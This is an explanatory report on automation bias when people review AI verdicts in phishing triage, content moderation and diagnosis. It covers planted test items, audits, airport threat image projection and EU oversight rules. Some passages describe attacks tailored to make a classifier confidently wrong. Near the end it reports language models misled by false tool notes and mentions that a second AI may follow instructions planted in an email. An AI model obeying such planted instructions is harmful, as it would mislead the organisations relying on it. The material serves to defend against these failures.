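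Many review tools probably create this imbalance by accident. Accepting a "harmless" verdict may take one click, while overruling it opens an incident form with a dozen fields. Overruling should take no more clicks than accepting. The analyst could press "suspicious" and move on, leaving someone else to fill in the form. Beck and colleagues similarly suggest having one group judge the AI's output and another correct it. If the second person also decides whether the email is malicious, she should first see it without the AI's verdict.

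Making it equally easy to accept or reject a figure would probably produce more false alarms, since participants who could reject a figure with one click also rejected more correct ones. Someone else would have to investigate these, so the work would shift to other people and might increase.

An organisation could go further and make accepting a verdict harder, for example by asking the analyst to name the evidence that an email is safe. At ten seconds each, this would add about two and a half hours for the 882 cleared emails. Analysts would soon learn which answer gets them to the next email fastest. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a frictionless interface can make oversight seem unnecessary, but friction on every item can also become routine.

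Other changes in the experiment helped less. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no consistent effect, unlike the payments in the maze studies. Showing three correct or three incorrect suggestions at the start did not noticeably change how people treated later ones. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules, and fewer clicks won't help reviewers who don't know what is wrong with an item.

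### A warning light for doctors

A nudge tries to direct people's attention without restricting their choices. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested one with 72 physicians who had training in AI. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

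Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured light beside each recommendation. According to the registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models each gave a confidence rating for the recommendation, and the average set the colour. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above this but below 100%, and green if all three ratings were 100%.

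Qazi and colleagues report that physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score covered all six cases and gave credit for reasoning and next steps as well as diagnosis, so it does not measure how many more wrong recommendations physicians rejected. The 7.6-point difference also combines the effects of the accuracy figure and the light. The light probably did more, because it points to the particular case that needs checking, and general warnings have done little in other studies.

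A phishing email tailored to one classifier may not fool three different models, and a red light could then expose it. If the email fools all three, the light turns green and reinforces the wrong verdict. Averaging the models' ratings can also hide a low one. Ratings of 98%, 98% and 74% average 90%, which would produce an orange light if the usual accuracy were 85%. For security work, it would be safer to base the colour on the lowest rating, but this would cause more false warnings, and analysts would start to ignore red lights if they appeared too often.

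### Hiding some verdicts and giving the AI the second look

An organisation can also change which verdicts reviewers see. It can hide the verdict on a random share of items, so that reviewers judge them unaided. It can also use the AI as a second reader. The analyst then examines every email alone and sees the AI's verdict only if she has passed an email that the AI classified as malicious, so she never sees a verdict of harmless.

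The table estimates how these arrangements would perform, using the earlier recall figures of 95% for ordinary attacks and 30% for tailored ones. The rates for analysts with and without a verdict come from Bono's phishing trial. The estimates for judge-first review and the second reader also use the pooled results from Berger and colleagues, in which people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong.

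| Arrangement | Ordinary attacks missed | Tailored attacks missed | False alarms on harmless emails the AI clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 18% | 18% | 35% |
| Verdict shown from the start | 14% | 36% | 14% |
| Verdict hidden on a random fifth | 15% | 32% | 18% |
| Judge-first review | 13% | 28% | 23% |
| AI as second reader | 12% | 16% | 35% |

The second reader does best against tailored attacks because the analyst never sees a false "harmless" verdict. When an attacker makes the AI confident and wrong, she is no worse off than without the AI. But she also loses the reassurance of correct "harmless" verdicts, so she raises two and a half times as many false alarms as she would if she saw the verdict from the start. Her review also takes as long as unaided review.

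These estimates combine results from different tasks, so the ranking is more useful than the exact percentages. They also assume that the analyst looks as carefully as she would if no AI checked her work. She may look less carefully if she expects the AI to catch what she misses, which would make a tailored attack more likely to succeed.

Hiding verdicts can also change how people treat the ones they still see. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people an AI adviser for eight personal finance decisions. For some participants, the AI withheld advice on two of the middle four decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, where self-rated experts accepted 53.3% of it if the AI had withheld advice earlier and 38.2% if it had not. Among other participants, the rates were 68.1% and 73.4%, which was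 not a significant difference.

All the advice in this experiment was sound, so greater acceptance was an improvement, but a SOC could not count on sound advice. The researchers had told participants that the selective AI would advise when its input was likely to help, which may have made its advice seem more reliable. An analyst who believes the AI gives a verdict only when its confidence is high may trust a false "harmless" verdict more. A system that hides only uncertain verdicts still shows the confident mistakes that attackers want analysts to see. Hiding verdicts at random avoids selecting for confidence, and the analyst should know that the choice is random.

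### Letting the AI handle some items alone

Conditional delegation lets people choose which items the AI decides alone. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, 240 crowdworkers acted as moderators. They searched comments for a word, saw how the AI had classified the results, and made the word a rule if they thought the AI handled such comments well. The AI could then act only on comments that contained one of the chosen words and that it judged toxic.

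The rules made the AI's flags more precise than when it worked alone. The combination also beat the word filters that moderators commonly write by hand when the AI had been trained on similar comments. The rules still helped an AI trained on different material, but the word filters performed better than the combination. The people choosing the rules could not fully compensate for an AI working on unfamiliar data, which is also what an inventive attacker would give it.

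The study prioritized precision over catching every toxic comment, so comments that matched no rule stayed up without review. A user could evade the rules by misspelling a word. Even with the word spelled correctly, a comment would stay up if it fooled the AI into a confident "harmless" verdict. Having a person review everything the AI doesn't remove would close both gaps but lose much of the time saved. A compromise that saves more time is to let the AI clear only items with a feature that outsiders can't fake, such as a valid signature from the company's own mail server, though an attacker who had taken over an employee's account could still get through.

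Some systems learn when to leave a decision to a person. Wolczynski and colleagues describe systems that predict whether the AI's advice would improve on a person's judgment, including one that adapts to the individual's strengths. In a hospital, such a system could compare past AI scores and clinicians' readings with confirmed diagnoses. If the AI had been right more often than clinicians on scans it scored as very low risk, the system would let the AI decide those and send scans with uncertain scores to a clinician.

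This division can work well on ordinary scans, where the reliability of low scores is known. But someone who alters a scan to get a very low score also gets it past the clinician, because the system doesn't send her scans with such scores. Retraining the system on past cases would not help unless those cases included scans that someone had found to be altered.

Sending a random tenth of the confident cases to a person would limit the damage. Suppose an attacker sends 20 emails that the AI always clears with high confidence, and analysts who don't see the verdict catch 82% of the ones they receive, the unaided rate in the table above. The analysts would catch only about 8% of the 20 emails, but they would have an 82% chance of catching at least one and could then search for the rest. A hospital facing a single altered scan would have only about an 8% chance of catching it, or less if the alteration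 also fooled the radiologist.

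## How can an organisation check and sustain its reviewers' vigilance?

An organisation can plant wrong verdicts to test whether its reviewers catch them. It can also re-examine a sample of the items that the AI and the reviewers have passed, although a sample of practical size will usually miss a small number of tailored attacks. Airports have long tested their X-ray screeners with planted threats, and their experience suggests that such tests can distinguish good screeners from weak ones but overstate how well all of them perform.

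### Rare attacks are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In the 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues that first drew wide attention to the effect, people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in 100 did (reported in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*).

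*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change, and professionals did not differ significantly from novices. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects and the researchers could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

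In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and instead attributed most misses to lapses in attention. The two explanations suggest different remedies. A reviewer who demands too much evidence needs a reason to believe attacks still occur, while one whose mind wanders may need shorter sessions.

*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) found the same effect in email. Participants handled 300 messages in a simulated office job, and attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of them. Attacks were most likely to succeed at the 1% rate. The security company Kaspersky points out that the participants were only 33 students, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox", in which automation that stops most attacks makes people worse at catching the rest.

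The earlier example of 1,000 items shows how this could happen. An AI with 80% recall left 20 harmful items among the 875 it cleared, or one in 44. With 98% recall, it would leave two among 857, or about one in 430. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of the harmful items left by the first AI but only 40% of those left by the second. Fewer ordinary attacks still get past both the AI and the reviewer when the AI is better, about one instead of six. But if an attacker's items always get a "harmless" verdict, the reviewer now catches 40% of them instead of 70%.

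### Making rare targets seem common

Several obvious remedies have failed in the laboratory. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists failed attempts, including showing people which parts of a display they had not looked at, filming them, and making them wait before answering. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in one series of experiments. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one improved detection: short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had found them. These bursts also increased false alarms.

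The benefit can last for a while after the burst ends. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which newly trained airport screeners searched five sets of bags. Banned objects were common only in the fourth set. The screeners found more of them there and kept doing better in the fifth, when the objects were rare again.

Becker and colleagues scattered the extra targets through the task instead. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 "probe" displays, each with a T that the researchers pointed out afterwards, helped the students find more of the other Ts without increasing false alarms.

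But the benefit did not extend to targets unlike the probes. When students searched for both T and O and every probe contained the same letter, they got no better at finding the other one. This may be because, as eye tracking in a later experiment showed, probes led people to look first at shapes resembling the target they had seen most often in probes, but did not make them inspect more of the display. A SOC that tests its analysts with copies of last year's phishing emails may therefore improve their detection of those emails but not of new kinds of attack.

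The number of probes matters too. The probes raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%, and Becker and colleagues concluded that the benefit came more from this apparent increase than from the feedback. Probes made up one item in six, a share few workplaces could sustain.

Feedback on ordinary items may even be harmful. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards answering "no target" in experiments that told people after every item whether they were right. When nearly every item is harmless, that feedback mostly reminds people how rare targets are. A SOC should tell analysts about the attacks they miss, but telling them they were right about each harmless email they pass could make them less vigilant.

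### Fictional bombs in real luggage

Airports use a related method called threat image projection (TIP). While a screener examines passengers' bags, the system adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to some of the X-rays, typically between 1% and 4%. If she presses the button for a suspected threat, the screen immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, she has to examine the bag again without the added image.

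In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of covert tests, in which people recruited by the airport tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners with better TIP scores also did better in the covert tests, with the odds of finding the real item rising by nearly half for each standard deviation of improvement in the TIP score.

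However, screeners found only 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for the fictional threats. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener with a TIP score of 90% will probably not find 90% of real threats. Their data also lacked a usable false alarm rate, so a screener could have scored high either by recognising threats well or by raising the alarm often.

The scores may be flattering partly because some fictional threats look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 TIP images and judged about a third of them unrealistic. Some bombs seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and other threats lay where no terrorist would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

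A follow-up study suggests that the visual flaws matter less than they seem to. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on the same images. Threats at an odd angle to the rest of the bag were easier to find, but removing that flaw would raise the miss rate only from 11.7% to an estimated 12.8%. The estimate does not cover implausible hiding places, which could also make the tests easier.

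It is less clear how much TIP helps screeners catch real threats. None of these airport studies compared screeners who had it with screeners who did not. At the airport in Buser's study, fictional threats appeared in 2.9% of bags, far more often than real bombs do but still within the range where most laboratory studies have found the prevalence effect.

Screeners can also learn a dangerous habit from TIP. Buser and colleagues explain that a screener who meets threats only through TIP may assume that a bag is safe when the system indicates that it added nothing. But a suspicious object in that bag could be a real threat, because TIP did not put it there.

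### Planting wrong verdicts in a review queue

A SOC can adapt the airport method by planting wrong AI verdicts, as Bono did in the Microsoft trial. It would disable any dangerous links in a known attack, label the attack "harmless" and add it to the ordinary queue as a seeded test item (one with a known answer). An analyst who passes it has accepted wrong advice.

An analyst who misses an attack after seeing the AI's verdict might have missed it without the verdict, so the SOC should also give the same attacks to other analysts with no verdict and compare the two miss rates. It should randomly assign which analysts see the verdict, and track false alarms on ordinary mail.

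Suppose each of ten analysts gets two attacks a week, one with a wrong verdict and one without a verdict. After ten weeks, the SOC has 100 results of each kind. If analysts missed 46 of the attacks with a wrong verdict and 17 of those without a verdict, as in Bono's trial, the wrong verdict would account for a 29-point increase in the miss rate, with a margin of error of about 12 points. That is precise enough for the SOC to know it has a problem, and to check later whether a change such as judge-first review has reduced it.

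Ten wrong-verdict tests are far too few to judge one analyst. If she missed five of them, her true miss rate could easily be anywhere from 20% to 80%. Buser and colleagues found that airports needed about 100 tests per screener before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people, and then only if the tests were hard enough. Decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, call for at least 80%, which took 214 tests on average, or about four years at one wrong-verdict test a week.

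A moderation team could do the same with a fake video labelled "authentic". The video should exist only in the review queue, so that approving it does not publish it. Harmless subjects, such as a fabricated product demonstration, would test detection without showing moderators more disturbing material.

Planting errors to measure analysts' trust also changes that trust. If one "harmless" verdict in 430 is wrong and the SOC adds one wrong verdict for every 100 real ones, analysts will see errors about five times as often as before. Those who learn the answers will have good reason to trust the AI less. The SOC might want lower trust if missed attacks are very harmful, but it should expect more false alarms.

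### How planted tests go wrong

Reviewers may learn to recognise the tests. A disabled link, an odd timestamp or a missing delivery record could reveal a test, and colleagues may tell each other what to look for. Scores would then rise without reviewers getting better at detecting real attacks. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, scores rose over the four years, but they could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or more familiar with the images. The scores also bunched near the top, so the airport needed twice as many tests to distinguish between screeners' performance. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

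A SOC can make its tests harder to recognise by sending them through the same mail system as all other email. It also needs to add new attacks to the tests regularly, preferably ones that have fooled the AI.

Testing can also cause resentment. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their TIP scores, which gives them a reason to look for tests rather than real threats. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes American screeners' complaints that parts of their annual exam caused needless anxiety and hurt their performance. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs American airport screening, responded with practice attempts and shorter, quarterly exams. Pass rates then rose, though practice alone could explain that. A SOC could avoid much of the problem by telling analysts that tests exist and reporting results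 only for the team as a whole.

A test can also trigger a real emergency response, because an analyst who catches a planted attack may block a supplier or wake the person on call for incidents. The system should therefore reveal the test as soon as she records her decision, and the incident lead should have a private list of current tests. Analysts also need to know that if the system does not identify an attack as a test, the attack is real. Otherwise, they may ignore a real attack because they assume it is a test.

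Hospitals have to be more careful still, because a planted scan with a tumour must never enter a real patient's record, where another doctor could act on it. Becker and colleagues suggest mixing scans with known cancers into a radiologist's workload and giving feedback after each one. A hospital could assign these scans to fictional patients in the reading list, as long as no result could reach a treatment system.

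### How much an audit can show

Planted tests show how reviewers respond to attacks the organisation already knows about. To look for unknown attacks, it can have someone thoroughly examine a random sample of cleared items.

Suppose the auditor checks 300 cleared emails and finds no attacks. If a share p of all cleared emails were malicious, the chance of drawing 300 harmless ones would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the SOC can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of its cleared emails are malicious. For a clean sample of n items, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/n.

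Even at 1%, the AI could be missing half of all attacks. Among 10,000 cleared emails, 1% would be 100 attacks, and the AI might have flagged only another 100. The auditor can also miss attacks, which raises the limit. It rises to 1.2% if she would recognise only 82% of attacks, roughly the rate of analysts without AI in Bono's trial, and to 1.8% if she sees the AI's verdict and recognises only 54%. Auditors should therefore work without seeing the verdict or the first reviewer's decision.

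Tailored attacks are harder to find because there may be so few of them. If 10,000 cleared emails include five, a random 5% sample of 500 emails has a 23% chance of containing at least one, and the auditor might still not recognise it. To raise that chance to 95%, the SOC would have to check about 4,500 emails, which would take around 180 hours at the pace of the unaided analysts in Bono's trial.

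The SOC can improve its chances by checking more of the emails that could do the most damage. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 emails ask for a payment or a password, and the SOC takes 400 of its 500 audits from that group. The table shows the chance that the sample contains at least one of the five attacks.

| How the SOC spreads 500 audits | Four of the five attacks are in the risky group | None are in the risky group |
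|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all 10,000 | 23% | 23% |
| 400 in the risky group, 100 elsewhere | 87% | 5% |

The last figure is the loss from guessing wrong. An attacker who knows which features attract an audit will avoid them if he can, so the best features are ones the attack needs to work. For example, a thief who wants a payment must eventually ask for one, although he could start with a friendly message that asks for nothing. The SOC should keep some audits purely random to catch attacks it has not thought of.

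Estimating the total number of missed attacks from a risk-weighted sample also requires a correction. In this example, the SOC checked 400 of the 1,000 emails in the risky group, so each attack found there counts as 2.5 attacks. Each one found among the ordinary emails counts as 90, so a single discovery there could change the estimate substantially.

### Staging an attack

A staged attack tests the AI and the reviewers together. The organisation asks a red team to write emails that its AI will clear, then sends them to real employees through the normal system. Unlike a random audit, this works even if no attacker has struck recently. It also shows whether employees report the emails and whether anyone responds in time.

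Catching a few staged attacks is weak evidence of vigilance, however. If reviewers caught all 20 staged attacks, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. The red team may also have less patience or fewer ideas than a real attacker.

Covert tests are difficult to keep secret. The TSA ran about 6,500 a year, mostly with local people posing as passengers. In 2015, it hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports. Screeners did worse in the contractor's tests than in the local ones, so the earlier scores had probably been too high. Officials suspected that screeners had known about some of the local tests. At seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted, staff said it was hard to find testers whom the screeners would not recognise.

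A SOC has the same problem if its analysts know the red team's habits or the web domains it favours. Occasionally hiring outsiders to run the exercise would show whether internal results are inflated. Someone senior still has to know about the exercise, so that nobody calls the police over a staged theft.

### Second checks that repeat the first mistake

Adding a second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to miss the same attacks. If each misses 46% of the attacks that the AI has cleared and their mistakes are unrelated, the pair will miss about 21%. If 30% of those attacks would fool any reviewer, and each reviewer still misses 46% overall, the pair will miss about 34%.

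Real pairs could do worse if the second reviewer sees the first one's decision. A reviewer who knows that both the AI and a colleague judged an input harmless is under strong pressure to agree. Becker and colleagues report that even among controlled experiments on pairs, some reduced the prevalence effect and others did not.

A second AI has a similar weakness. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested how language models respond to another program's mistakes. The models had to find security flaws in pieces of code, with notes from a tool that had analysed the code. Some notes falsely stated that the code contained a necessary safety check. Others wrongly reported that an existing check was missing. The models could have caught either kind of mistake by reading the code.

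False assurances did more harm than false alarms. One DeepSeek model found 75% of the flawed pieces of code with true notes and 64% with false assurances. In a later test, four of seven models lost 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. On code without the flaw, they raised the same DeepSeek model's accuracy from 67% to 79%, because the alarm led it to look for the check and find it. Bono's analysts showed a similar asymmetry.

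Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. The most promising instruction raised accuracy by 18 points on one set of examples, then failed on new ones. The researchers got better results from a separate step, in which they asked the model to check each note against the code on its own, then showed it which notes were false. On 300 new pairs of flawed and corrected code, this step raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, which was not statistically significant.

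The experiment covered 11 versions of models from four Chinese companies, and all of the code was in C or C++, so the results may not hold for other models and tasks. Still, the finding is a good reason not to give a second AI the first one's verdict or summary. If the email contains planted instructions, even a second AI that reads it afresh may follow them. A more independent check would use evidence that the sender did not write, such as the company's purchase records.

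People could use the separate step too. If an AI clears an email because "this supplier has sent invoices from the same address before", a second reviewer could receive only that claim and look it up, without knowing what the AI concluded from it.

### Legal duties of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much (which the Act calls "automation bias"), and disregard or reverse its output. For some systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

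These duties do not apply yet. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses that the Act lists, including emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. A phishing filter or a moderation classifier would usually fall outside the high-risk category.

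The EU's Digital Services Act matters more for moderation. Article 20 lets users challenge a platform's decision, and requires that qualified staff supervise decisions on these complaints, which can't be made solely by automated means. People who reported a post can complain if the platform leaves it up, so the process can also reveal false negatives, but only if someone has recognised the fake.

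Neither article specifies how many wrong verdicts a reviewer may accept. If a platform's qualified reviewer agreed with the AI on nearly every complaint, an outsider could not tell from that alone whether she was checking carefully. The trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggested that awareness is also a weak safeguard.

No one can yet measure what Article 14 changes, but American airports offer a rough comparison. A 2001 law requires tests of screeners at work, and retraining for those who fail. The law changed what the TSA did, as the agency ran thousands of tests a year, but it was less successful at producing reliable information. Covert test scores were inflated, and GAO found that nearly 14% of airports had submitted no TIP results in 2013, although TSA policy required them every month. Some airports had switched TIP off for long periods because it did not work with new X-ray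 machines, and the TSA had no process for identifying missing results.

Outside scrutiny helped. GAO later recorded that, after the audit, the TSA issued new instructions and began sending its regions monthly lists of airports with missing data. The TSA was slower to act on the test results. In 2019, GAO reviewed the covert tests again and watched 26 of them. According to the trade publication HSToday, GAO concluded that the TSA had become better at running the tests, but that its new process for fixing the weaknesses they exposed had not fully worked.
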